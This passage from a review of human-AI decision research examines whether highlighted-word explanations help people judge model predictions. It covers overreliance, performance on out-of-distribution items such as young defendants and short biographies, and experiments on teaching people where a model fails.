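Fairly good evidence indicates that intuitions affect how much people trust a prediction. Besides the income experiment, *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) compared laypeople with domain experts on tasks such as telling male from female monarch butterflies. Experts trusted the model more when the explanation matched their own knowledge. Laypeople tended to trust it more when the explanation accurately reflected how the model worked, although not all of those results were statistically significant.

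Not every study finds this effect. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs after seeing a model's estimate. They rated random explanations as less reasonable than good ones (4.71 against 5.37 out of 7), but bad explanations didn't significantly change how close their guesses were to the model's. The study's estimates of this effect were too imprecise to rule out a shift of more than a year, so it may have missed a modest one. It seems that people can recognise a poor explanation without changing their decision, as with the four biographies where people disliked the highlights but still followed the AI.

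The evidence that intuitions make highlights improve accuracy is much weaker. None of these studies compared accuracy while varying both people's intuitions and whether they saw highlights. Wang and Yin's result for calibrated trust comes closest, because following the model only when it is right leads to better decisions. But their crime and forest tasks differ in more than familiarity, so we can't tell whether familiarity caused the result.

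Basing trust on whether highlights match one's own beliefs can also mislead people, because a sensible-looking highlight can accompany a wrong prediction and an absurd-looking one, such as "Chicago", can accompany a right one. People may not notice that they are being misled. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a trial on matching academic papers to suitable reviewers, in which most participants who saw highlights found them helpful but made significantly worse decisions.

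An intuition is most useful when it differs from what the model has already learned. In a study by Valerie Chen and colleagues, people whose unaided answers agreed with the AI's more often tended to be less accurate with feature-based explanations (correlations of −0.34 for incomes and −0.41 for biographies). With 13 people per task, either correlation could easily be due to chance. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who makes the same mistakes as the model will find its highlights convincing when it is wrong.

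One way to use intuitions deliberately is to ask people what they consider relevant and then show only the parts of an explanation that match their answers. In two experiments, people given these "selective explanations" showed less overreliance and made better decisions. But some of the benefit came from the chance to give input, so it may not all be due to better-chosen explanations.

The claim that highlights help more when people have intuitions is too broad. Intuitions make people more selective about which predictions they accept, but the highlights themselves seem to change their choices only a little. Being selective makes people more accurate only if most of the predictions they reject are wrong, and there is little reason to expect that for hotel reviews.

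## Do highlights still help when test items differ from the model's training data?

Models usually make more mistakes on items unlike their training data, so people who reject a model's prediction on such items are more likely to be right. The hotel-review experiments couldn't show whether this helps people, because the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews. Liu and colleagues argue that this common practice of randomly splitting one dataset is the best case for the model and leaves people little to add. They expected people to notice when a pattern the model had learned no longer applied.

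Highlights may also get worse on items that differ from the training data. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) describes earlier work in which people found explanations less plausible on text from a new domain. It also describes an argument that explanations can then pick out accidental features of the training data. A 2019 experiment cited in *HoT* found that poor highlights can lower people's accuracy. A shift in the data could therefore give people more errors to catch while making the highlights less useful for catching them.

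### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues ran the same experiment on three tasks. In the pretrial task, people predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For both tasks, they saw seven facts about each defendant, such as age, race and criminal record. In the biography task, the only one with highlighted words in running text, people sorted short online biographies into the same five professions as in the think-aloud study.

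For each task, the researchers trained a linear support vector machine on part of the data and excluded another part. They trained the pretrial model on data from defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. For the reoffending model, the age cutoff was 26. They trained the biography model on texts of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were out-of-distribution. The in-distribution test items were new cases from the same range as the training data.

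Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, 216 in each of six conditions. Each participant judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution items, drawn at random from pools of 180 each.

| Examples before the task | Help during the task |
|---|---|
| Two, with no AI help | None |
| Five or six, with static help | None |
| Five or six, with static help | Static |
| Five or six, with interactive help | None |
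| Five or six, with interactive help | Static |
| Five or six, with interactive help | Interactive |

Static help showed the model's predicted label and signed highlights, which coloured all seven facts about a defendant or the ten most important words in a biography. Interactive help also let people change the facts or delete words and see the effect on the prediction. In every condition but the first, people took a quiz after each training example on which features supported which label.

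### Why the gap between people and the model narrowed

The people in the first condition had no help from the AI, so their results show how much the shift changed the comparison between people and the model, apart from any effect of highlights.

| Task | Items | Unaided people | Model | People minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | In-distribution | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| Pretrial | Out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
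| Reoffending | In-distribution | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| Reoffending | Out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| Biographies | In-distribution | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| Biographies | Out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

People came closer to the model in all three tasks. The amount by which they caught up equals the model's fall plus any change in their own accuracy:

| Task | Model's fall | Change in people's accuracy | Narrowing of the gap |
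|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | 13.4 | −5.0 | 8.4 |
| Reoffending | 9.4 | −5.5 | 3.9 |
| Biographies | 7.5 | +4.9 | 12.4 |

In both tasks about defendants, people and the model were less accurate on the younger defendants, and the gap between them narrowed only because the model's accuracy fell more. If people's accuracy had held steady, they would have beaten the model by 5.9 points in the pretrial task and 3.9 in the reoffending task. In the biography task, the model's drop in accuracy accounts for about 60% of the narrowing, and people's better results on short texts account for the rest.

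A smaller gap under shift is therefore no evidence that highlights work better there, since it appeared among people who had none.

### Comparing people with and without help

Real-time assistance helped with biographies. On the longer texts, all three groups with help during the task did better than all three without it (p < 0.001). The same was true on the shorter texts (p < 0.05), except that the group with interactive training and static help no longer did significantly better than the unaided group. Most of the benefit over unaided people therefore remained after the shift.

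In the two tasks about defendants, the model's help made no significant difference to accuracy on either in-distribution or out-of-distribution items. The p-values for differences among the six conditions were 0.432 in distribution and 0.184 out of distribution for the pretrial task, and 0.274 and 0.430 for the reoffending task. With groups of this size, the experiment should usually have detected a benefit of five or six percentage points but could easily have missed one of two or three.

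Help may still have benefited people less on short biographies than on long ones. Unaided people scored significantly higher on the short ones, by 4.9 points, while no other group did. If a group with help scored the same on both, its benefit over unaided people would be 4.9 points smaller on the short texts. But the two groups who had training and then worked alone didn't score significantly higher on short texts either, so some of the unaided group's difference may be chance. Liu and colleagues analyzed the condition and the kind of item together, but they don't report whether the shift changed the effect of help.

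A smaller benefit is to be expected under distribution shift, because the model's advantage over unaided people was smaller. Someone who always copied the model's label would have beaten unaided people by 20.6 points on long biographies but only by 8.2 on short ones. For young defendants, copying would have gained 1.6 points in the reoffending task and lost 0.9 in the pretrial task. The benefit of assistance can therefore shrink under distribution shift even if people use the highlights equally well.

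### Comparing people with the model

In distribution, every group in every task was less accurate than the model (p < 0.001). Out of distribution, every group was still less accurate than the model on biographies (p < 0.001). In the two tasks with young defendants, people and the model were about equally accurate. Five of the twelve groups in those tasks scored slightly above the model, but none significantly. Three of those five had no help on the screen while they decided, so there is little reason to credit the highlights. A lead of about five points would probably have been significant, so it is unlikely that people were much more accurate than the model.

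People's deficit was still significantly smaller out of distribution in nearly every group. In the pretrial task, the exception was the group that had static training and no help afterwards. For the unaided group in the reoffending task, the paper reports a significant difference in its text but none in a figure caption.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that people and AI together are most likely to outperform either alone when their separate accuracies are similar. Similar accuracy doesn't seem to be enough, since assistance didn't produce complementary performance on young defendants in the pretrial task, where unaided people and the model were less than a point apart.

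This experiment gives little support to the common claim that the gains from highlights vanish under distribution shift. On biographies, most of the gain over unaided people remained. On the tasks about defendants, highlights gave no significant gain even without the shift. People with highlights did not outperform the model without the shift either, and the shift reduced their deficit. The results are compatible with a weaker claim, that help with biographies is less useful when the texts are short. They come from one text task and one kind of shift, so a different shift could still eliminate the benefit.

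### Why overreliance fell for defendants but not for biographies

People agreed with fewer of the model's mistakes on young defendants than on older ones. The drop was significant in all six pretrial groups (p < 0.001) and in three of the six reoffending groups (p < 0.01). In the biography task, only the unaided group showed a significant drop.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people could recognise that the model was less reliable on young defendants. However, overreliance also fell among people who never saw a prediction during the task. These people can't have been judging the model, and their "agreement" with it means only that they happened to give the same answer. At least part of the drop must therefore come from the items themselves.

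The published figures allow a rough reconstruction for the unaided group in the pretrial task. In distribution, people agreed with the model about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Overall agreement was about ten points lower out of distribution. Combined with the accuracies above, this gives:

| Defendants | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
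|---|---|---|
| 25 or over | about 80% | about 80% |
| Under 25 | about 73% | about 66% |

With older defendants, people were no more likely to disagree with the model when it was wrong than when it was right. People and the model probably relied on the same patterns, such as a long record leading to more trouble, and both got the exceptions wrong. With young defendants, people disagreed with 34% of the model's wrong predictions and 27% of its right ones. That ratio of about 1.3 is just above the 1.2 needed to break even with a model that is 55% accurate, so people were less than a percentage point more accurate than the model.

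Seeing the model's label had the opposite effect. All three groups that had help during the task agreed with more wrong predictions than the unaided group did, both on young defendants in the pretrial task and on short biographies. Since this didn't lower their accuracy, they must also have agreed with more right predictions.

Five of the six groups agreed with correct predictions significantly more often on short biographies than on long ones. Liu and colleagues propose that people feel more confident when they have more text and so overrule correct predictions more readily. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw no predictions, and so had nothing to overrule, showed the same pattern. People may simply have found short biographies easier, perhaps because such biographies have room for little besides the person's job.

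Even if people's rate of overreliance stays the same, they can make more errors under distribution shift because the model is wrong more often. The biography model was wrong on 15.9% of long texts and 23.4% of short ones. If people followed the same share of its mistakes on both, they would be misled nearly 50% more often on the short texts. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found the same mechanism with two language models, one wrong on 31% of questions and the other on 58%. Users of the weaker model switched from right answers to wrong ones more often, almost entirely because they received more wrong advice; the two groups were about equally likely to follow it.

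Overreliance may not fall under every shift. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a formula for combining human and AI predictions on some topics and tested it on a topic left out. The relationship between human and AI predictions changed with the topic in ways that were hard to anticipate. People's mistakes happened to overlap less with the model's on young defendants, but they might overlap more on another group.

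### Letting people experiment with the prediction

Liu and colleagues found that interactive explanations neither improved accuracy significantly nor reduced overreliance compared with static ones, whether or not the test items resembled the model's training data. In the pretrial task, the group given interactive explanations throughout had the highest overreliance. The researchers had hoped that interaction would help people spot the model's errors. For example, someone who changes a defendant's age from 40 to 20 and sees the prediction flip may decide that the model puts too much weight on youth.

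In both tasks about defendants, people nevertheless found interactive help more useful than static help during the task (p < 0.001). They also spent longer on the task, with a median of 12 minutes in the interactive conditions and 7 in the others. In a pilot study with 15 students, some played with the controls at length, while others used them only when prompted. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

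Interactive explanations may also have changed which features people relied on. After the task, participants named the three features that had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, those who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence and less likely to name prior convictions, a better predictor. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex and less likely to name the severity of the charge.

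Liu and colleagues worry that interaction reinforces existing biases. The survey doesn't prove this, since it records only what people said about their decisions. Race was also among the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so paying attention to it wasn't necessarily a mistake for prediction. The researchers say, however, that a model in real use should not include race or gender. The result is a reason to be cautious about an interface that people like but that doesn't make them more accurate.

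### How the design affects the results

The researchers chose test items that would clearly lower the model's accuracy. They decided against dividing defendants or biographies by gender because this changed the model's accuracy by only 1 point in the pretrial task and 3 points for biographies. They tried three ways of dividing defendants by age in the pretrial data and kept the one with the biggest drop. They then drew the pools of 180 items with five random seeds and used the seed that gave the largest drop.

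The choice of seed could greatly affect the measured drop in accuracy. With pools this small, chance alone would make the drop vary between draws with a standard deviation of four or five points, and the largest of five draws would overstate the true drop by five or six points on average. On the final pools, the model's accuracy fell by 11.1 points for pretrial, 9.4 for reoffending and 7.2 for biographies (Liu, 2024, *Empowering Humans with Machines*). Chance could therefore account for half or more of each drop. The experiment can still show how people behave when a model makes more errors, but it is weak evidence of how far a model's accuracy will fall on younger defendants or shorter texts.

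Test items that differed from the training data also differed in difficulty. Unaided people found young defendants harder to judge and short biographies easier, so the two tasks differed in more than their subject. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* found that AI helped people most on harder questions. If that also holds for biographies, AI would help less with short ones even if the model had been trained on them.

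The share of the text that was highlighted also changed. A text of 281 characters has fewer than 50 words, so ten highlighted words cover at least a fifth of it. In a longer biography, they cover a smaller share and do more to direct the reader's attention.

The biography study also can't separate the effect of highlights from that of the predicted label, because no group saw one without the other. On fake reviews, Lai and Tan found that the label alone accounted for about half of the total improvement. In the biography study, it may have accounted for all of it. The biography results therefore show only that labels and highlights together still helped after the shift.

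Every group with help during the task had also trained with five or six explained examples, while the unaided group saw only two plain ones. But people with static training and static help did better on both long and short biographies than people with the same training and no help during the task, so the training alone can't explain the benefit. No untrained group had help, so we can't tell whether it would have worked as well without the training.

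People also had to work out for themselves which items were unfamiliar to the model. *Warnings and Endorsements* hypothesises that they adjust too little for this unfamiliarity unless something alerts them to it.

### Experiments since 2021

Later experiments have varied either the distribution shift or the highlights. Apparently none has varied both and measured how well people decide, although several come close.

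Researchers can expose people to more model errors without shifting the data by selecting examples the model gets wrong. *Selective Explanations* (2023) used LIME to highlight words in film reviews, with a BERT model that was right on 85.2% of test reviews. The training and test reviews came from the same collection, but the researchers chose the 20 reviews for the task so that the model was wrong on half of them. This design is useful for studying overreliance, but the errors occur on reviews similar to the training data, and people may misjudge those same reviews.

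*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* includes a study of textbook passages that involved a modest shift. The researchers trained the classifier on only the first 70% of each textbook so that it would have flaws for people to correct. Later chapters cover different topics, so some of their vocabulary would be new to the classifier. But the study didn't compare shifted and unshifted passages, so it can't show whether the highlights became less useful.

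*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) abruptly changed the quality of the AI's advice in an experiment that didn't use highlights. Its measure of advantageous moves was 0.696 in the ten trials before the change and 0.208 in the five trials after it, and recovered only to 0.328 over the next five. People's unaided first answers hardly changed, so the loss came from the advice. This design separates the model's accuracy from the difficulty of the items, which changed together in Liu and colleagues' work. The results suggest that people are slow to adjust when a model that has been reliable starts to fail. The same problem could arise when a model is given unfamiliar items, but the experiment didn't test whether highlights would help people notice sooner.

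### Different ways to make items unfamiliar

"Out-of-distribution" covers many kinds of difference. According to the review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), researchers don't agree on which kinds of generalisation matter for language models, and they test them in many ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides distribution shift into covariate, label and concept shift, which is a useful starting point. The hotel-review examples below are invented.

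| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How common different texts are | Many more reviews are about airport hotels |
| Label | How common each label is | Fakes make up a tenth of reviews instead of half |
| Concept | What a given text implies about the label | Writers of fakes stop naming the city, so "Chicago" is no longer a clue |

If a covariate shift makes "Chicago" less common but it remains a good clue, a red mark on it is still useful when it appears. If a concept shift changes what the word indicates, the same mark would mislead people. Liu and colleagues balanced the labels in their test data and created a covariate shift by changing the mix of ages or text lengths. That change may also have caused a concept shift if, for example, the same criminal record implies a different risk at 20 than at 40.

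Researchers can make test items differ from the training data by holding out one range of a feature, as Liu and colleagues did, or by leaving out an entire topic. They can also take items from another source, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they moved their religion classifier from newsgroups to websites, or test people on a group that the model treats differently. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), people judged two American and two Asian applicants for graduate school with help from a model whose training data had biased it towards Americans. With only two cases of each kind, the study was exploratory.

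Altering the text gives the most control over the shift. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typos, then added typos to a chosen percentage of the words. The researchers could set the size of the shift and knew the model had seen essentially nothing like it. But typos rarely change the right answer for a human reader, so a highlight experiment based on them would test a narrow kind of unfamiliarity.

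In research on explanations, "out-of-distribution" can also describe the altered texts used to produce highlights. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that many methods find important words by deleting or masking them, which gives the model texts unlike its training data. LIME does this even when the original review is ordinary, so its highlights may partly reflect how the model reacts to altered text. A highlight may therefore be untrustworthy even when the test item resembles the training data.

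### When nobody knows what the model was trained on

Anyone can check whether a new review resembles the 1,280 hotel reviews used to train a classifier. It is much harder to check whether a test item resembles a large language model's training data. *Test of Time* (2025) notes that most developers of leading models don't release their training data, even when they release the models themselves. The hotel reviews have been public for years, so a current model may have been trained on them and their correct answers.

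Part of the difficulty is that such a model has no single set of training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, deal with this by defining shift separately for each stage of training. The stages usually include pretraining on a vast amount of text, training on examples of instructions and responses, and further training on feedback such as people's preferences. Some models then get extra training for a particular task, known as fine-tuning. An item x is out-of-distribution for stage k if

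pₖ(x) < τₖ

where pₖ(x) is the probability of the item under that stage's data and τₖ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding request in an unusual format, which may resemble the pretraining data but not the instruction examples. The model could then have the necessary knowledge and still fail to follow the request.

The definition doesn't give the probabilities, and Wang and colleagues accept that researchers often have no sample of the pretraining data to estimate them from. But if researchers fine-tune a language model on long biographies and test it on short ones, they still know that the short ones are out-of-distribution for fine-tuning, even though the pretraining data surely included plenty of them. If the model's accuracy barely drops, pretraining may have made the shift harmless.

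Another approach is to test a model on items written after its training ended, since it can't have trained on them. *ANCHOR-RE* (2026) used 100 articles published in 2026 to test a system that extracts facts from biomedical articles. However, a new article may still resemble the training data, and a model's training data may not have a single end date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that training data often end well before a model's release and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training.

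Later items aren't necessarily harder for a model either. *InteractBench* (2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on programming problems grouped by year of release. The models' scores changed gradually as the test was restricted to later problems, with no sudden drop. In an experiment on highlights, splitting the items by date could therefore leave the model's accuracy almost unchanged and give people no additional errors to catch. Researchers would have to measure the model's accuracy on both sets before interpreting what people did.

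With fully open models, researchers can search the training data directly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between text written by an OLMo model and the trillions of words the model was trained on. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) looks for passages with similar meaning, which also catches paraphrases. Both examine what a model writes, but the same kind of search could rank hotel reviews by how closely they resemble the training data. Similarity of meaning would be the better guide, because a new review of a Chicago hotel would have no exact match but could still follow every pattern the model had learned.

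## Can people be taught where the model fails?

A tutorial can teach people a model's patterns without showing them its mistakes. In the 2020 hotel-review tutorial, the classifier had labelled all ten examples correctly. The classifier was right on 86.3% of new reviews, so by chance it would label ten random ones all correctly about 23% of the time (0.863¹⁰). The tutorial took its examples from the training data, which a classifier usually fits better than new text, so an error-free set was probably even more likely. Even a typical sample of ten new reviews would contain only one or two errors, too few to reveal a pattern.

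Teaching people about a model's errors can help them reject more of its wrong predictions but few of its right ones. It can also just make them less willing to follow the model at all. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly and a person rejects ten of its labels. If they pick the ten at random, they will typically reject eight right labels and two wrong ones, and get 74 reviews right. If they reject eight wrong labels and two right ones, they get 86 right, with the same 90% agreement with the model.

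Few experiments on teaching people where a model fails have used highlighted words. *To Err Is AI!* showed highlights throughout. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) showed them during the lessons but not afterwards. The other studies below did not use highlights, so their findings apply to highlights only by analogy.

### Debugging the model before using it

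*To Err Is AI!* tested whether people could learn where a model fails by seeing many of its mistakes. Its 234 participants read the guidelines from the 2020 tutorial and then judged hotel reviews from the same collection. For each review, they gave their own answer, saw a BERT model's label and signed LIME highlights on ten words, and then gave a final answer. Participants judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten. The model was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

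For 177 people, the middle eight reviews were a debugging exercise. They decided whether the model's label was right and corrected any highlights that seemed wrong. The screen then showed whether the label was right and which corrections they had missed. The researchers had worked out the correct highlights by hand from the guidelines. The other 57 people judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

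The model was wrong on four of these eight reviews. Highlights counted as informative if someone who knew the guidelines could easily use them to find the right answer, which was true of two of the reviews the model got wrong and two of those it got right. The exercise taught people that sensible highlights don't guarantee a correct label, but it gave them no simple way to recognise the next mistake, so they still had to work out the answer for themselves.

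The researchers also varied the order of the eight reviews. One group saw them in random order. A "decreasing impression" group started with correct labels and informative highlights and ended with wrong labels and uninformative highlights. An "increasing impression" group saw the reverse order.

| Measure, before and after debugging | All debugging groups | Worst examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
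| Agreement with the model | 68% → 66% | 71% → 66% |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |

People who had debugged the model followed less of its good advice and were no better at resisting its bad advice. Their accuracy fell significantly.

Refusing good advice lowers accuracy substantially when the model is right 80% of the time. Suppose people alone get 60% of reviews right, whether or not the model does. In ten reviews, they would start out wrong on 3.2 of the eight the model gets right, and right on 1.2 of the two it gets wrong. Taking good advice 8 percentage points less often would then lose them about 0.26 correct answers per ten reviews, while keeping their own right answers 3 points less often would lose them only 0.04. To make up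 for the lost good advice, they would have had to resist bad advice about 21 points more often.

Debugging may not have caused the decline. The changes from the first ten reviews to the last ten did not differ significantly among the four groups, one of which had done no debugging. Participants took 51 minutes on average, so some may have been tired.

The researchers suspect that a bad first impression made people underestimate the model, or that the exercise made its highlights seem less plausible. On average, participants thought the model had got 5.8 of the ten reviews right, when it had got eight. But the average across all groups was 5.81 for the first set and 5.79 for the second, so people seem to have held this low opinion before any debugging. The model was wrong on half of the debugging reviews, so anyone who did lower their estimate afterwards was reasoning sensibly from a misleading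 sample. The researchers chose that error rate to encourage a critical attitude without revealing the model's real accuracy.

The evidence that order matters is weak. Leaving out people who copied the model every time, 14 of the 60 people who saw the best examples first did about as well as the model or better on the last ten reviews. So did 9 of the 58 who saw the worst first, 9 of the 59 who saw them in random order and 11 of the 57 who did no debugging. The researchers regard these results as partial support for an effect of order, but the difference between best first and worst first is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily produce it.

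The tutorial on self-assessment in *Knowing About Knowing* also included AI mistakes and had no significant overall effect. In both experiments, people saw that the AI could be wrong but got little help in predicting when. Because everyone in *To Err Is AI!* saw highlights, it can't show whether debugging changes the effect of highlights.

### Choosing examples that show when to defer

Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people when to let a model decide. Their method selects examples based on how seeing them would change what a person does. SP-LIME instead selects examples that cover the model's important words, regardless of how good the person or the model is at the task.

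The method starts with a set of items with known answers that the model wasn't trained on. For each item, it compares the person's expected error with the model's. The right lesson is to defer to the model if the person's expected error is at least as large, and to answer alone otherwise.

It then assumes a simple picture of how people learn. Each teaching example zᵢ has a region around it, made up of every item z that is similar enough:

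K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ

K measures similarity, and γᵢ sets how far the lesson extends. When a new item falls inside a region, the person applies that example's lesson. If it falls inside several, they weight the lessons by similarity. If it falls inside none, they decide as they did before the teaching.

A greedy algorithm chooses the examples and their regions together, adding at each step the pair that would remove the most errors. In the strictest version, every item in a region must have the same correct lesson as the example at its centre.

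A hypothetical case shows why the size of the region matters. A person gets 60% of questions right on any topic and never defers to the model. The model gets all 30 music questions right, all 20 geography questions right, and all 50 plant questions wrong. A music example whose region covers all 30 music questions prevents 12 errors, so the algorithm picks it first. A geography example prevents eight and comes next. A plant example prevents none, since the person already answers those questions alone. But if the music region is too wide and includes 20 plant questions, the person also defers on those and loses 12 right answers, which cancels the gain.

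For the strict version, Mozannar and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee as SP-LIME's. If learners behave as the theory assumes, the chosen examples remove at least 63% of the errors that the best possible set of the same size would remove. In a simulation with images, four examples raised such a learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

### What people did with the lessons

The experiment with real people used questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers removed a supporting sentence from each pair, so some questions had no certain answer. They first examined a leading question-answering model and found only a few small regions where it failed. They therefore simulated a model whose errors were easier to describe, because it was always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics.

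Each of the nine lessons began with a question. After answering, participants learned whether they were right and saw the model's answer. They then saw two contrasting questions, one just inside the region and one just outside, with words highlighted by LIME, along with the ten words that best characterised the region. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words, for example that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geography. They could consult these rules during the test.

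The model got seven of the 15 test questions right. Participants could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the model answer, but they saw neither its answer nor any highlights. A comparison group had lessons based on examples that LIME selected, nine to solve and nine more to read. Another group had no lessons but, unlike the others, could see the model's answer before deciding. Each group had 50 people.

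The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match. The model alone scored 46.7. The last two columns are estimates based on the published averages and the assumption that each of the model's answers was either completely right or completely wrong.

| Group | Overall score | Deferred when the model was right | Deferred when the model was wrong |
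|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from the new method | 58.2 | 60% | 51% |
| Lessons from LIME's examples | 52.9 | 47% | 44% |
| No lessons, model's answer visible | 57.6 | 61% | 39% |

People taught by the new method were slightly selective, and those taught with LIME's examples were hardly selective at all. The most selective people had received no teaching but could see the model's answer. Mozannar and colleagues point out that some of them may have pressed the button whenever the model's answer matched their own, because that took less effort than selecting the answer by hand.

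Mozannar and colleagues conclude that their lessons helped people recognise when not to defer to the model. On questions that people chose to answer themselves, those taught by the new method scored 67.6, significantly higher than the 56.9 after LIME's lessons or the 57.6 without lessons. But they still deferred on about half the questions the model got wrong, and they may have scored higher partly because they kept the questions they found easy.

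Half of the people taught by the new method wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 of the 50 taught with LIME's examples. Those with accurate rules scored 62.8, about nine points more than the rest of their group. This doesn't prove that the rules caused the better scores, since careful people probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. Even people with accurate rules deferred to the model on roughly 47% of the questions it got wrong, although their own notes on where it failed were on the screen.

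The experiment has no group that received neither lessons nor the model's answer, so it can't show how much the lessons helped compared with no teaching. Both kinds of lesson included highlights, so it also can't show whether the highlights helped.

### Which errors people can learn to expect

The simulated model's errors followed topics, which people can name. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied more complicated error patterns, using a game without text or highlights. In the game, an AI called Marvin classified objects on an assembly line as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's verdict or have the answer computed, which earned and cost them nothing. Accepting a correct verdict earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

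With these payments, accepting Marvin's advice is worthwhile only when Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, because the expected gain, 4p, must be greater than the expected loss, 16(1 − p), where p is the probability that Marvin is right. Players could not tell for themselves which of the coloured shapes were defective, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

One player's Marvin failed on every small circle. After a costly mistake, the player stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of the player's errors came before round 45. A tutorial with eight or ten examples gives people far less opportunity to make and correct such wrong guesses.

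Three things affected how well people learned:

- Simple patterns were easier. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when he failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles.
- Players generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.
- Consistency helped. When all errors fell inside the pattern, players improved over time, even if Marvin was sometimes right there. When he was wrong on 85% of objects inside the pattern and 15% outside it, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

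The payments may explain part of that last result. When Marvin never failed outside the pattern, accepting its verdict there earned four cents. With a 15% error rate, accepting earned only one cent on average (4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15), and a player risked losing 16 cents. A cautious player might have understood the pattern and still declined to accept the verdict. Each condition also had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter.

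Hotel reviews are a hard case on all three counts. A reader might learn that the classifier tends to mistake genuine reviews for fakes when they name Chicago. But other words often outweigh "Chicago", so the classifier gets many of those reviews right, and it also makes mistakes on reviews that never name the city. The reviews contain thousands of different words, compared with a handful of features in the game. Highlights might still make such a pattern easier to notice, because "Chicago" would appear in dark red each time it contributed to an error. This extrapolates from coloured shapes to prose, however, and any benefit would be limited to people who learn the right answers afterwards.

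People could also read a description of where the model fails instead of learning it themselves. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how well an AI performed on particular subgroups of items. Their 225 participants worked on fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds, and the descriptions could make them more accurate. This approach is the most promising for hotel reviews, but somebody first has to find a subgroup on which the model reliably does badly.

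### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People might also expect an AI to struggle where they would struggle themselves. If so, errors on easy tasks should damage their trust more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 people and no highlights. Participants watched an AI tool turn ten written prompts into diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

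Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.161).

As errors increased, participants lowered their bids less than the odds justified. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen should have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on how many errors they had seen. That maximum fell by 44% between one error and five, but the average bid fell by only 22%. Bids were low in general, possibly because participants had to write their own prompts.

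The experiment gives good evidence that people generally lost trust in the tool, since they relied on it less after more errors. But the averages combine bids for simple and complex diagrams, so they don't show whether people learned to avoid the tool for the kind of diagram it got wrong.

In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never follow AI-related content bid significantly less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that most people respond to how clearly they can see the pattern of errors, and both patterns were easy to see in this experiment. They propose next testing errors tied to less noticeable features, such as unusual characters in the labels. A classifier's weak points in a long review would probably also be less noticeable.

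### Warning people about unfamiliar items

A general lesson about machine learning, such as watching for items unlike the training data, could be useful even when nobody has mapped a particular model's mistakes. Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on models under covariate shift (*You'd Better Stop!*, 2021) and then studied lessons on machine learning for people without a technical background (*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, 2022).

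Such a lesson can make people more selective only if they can tell which items are unfamiliar to the model. Suppose a model is right on 85% of familiar reviews and 60% of unfamiliar ones, a person is right on 70% of each kind, and half the reviews are unfamiliar. Always copying the model gives 72.5% accuracy. Someone who copies it on familiar reviews and uses their own judgement on the rest gets 77.5%. Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart and responds to the lesson by ignoring the model gets 70%.

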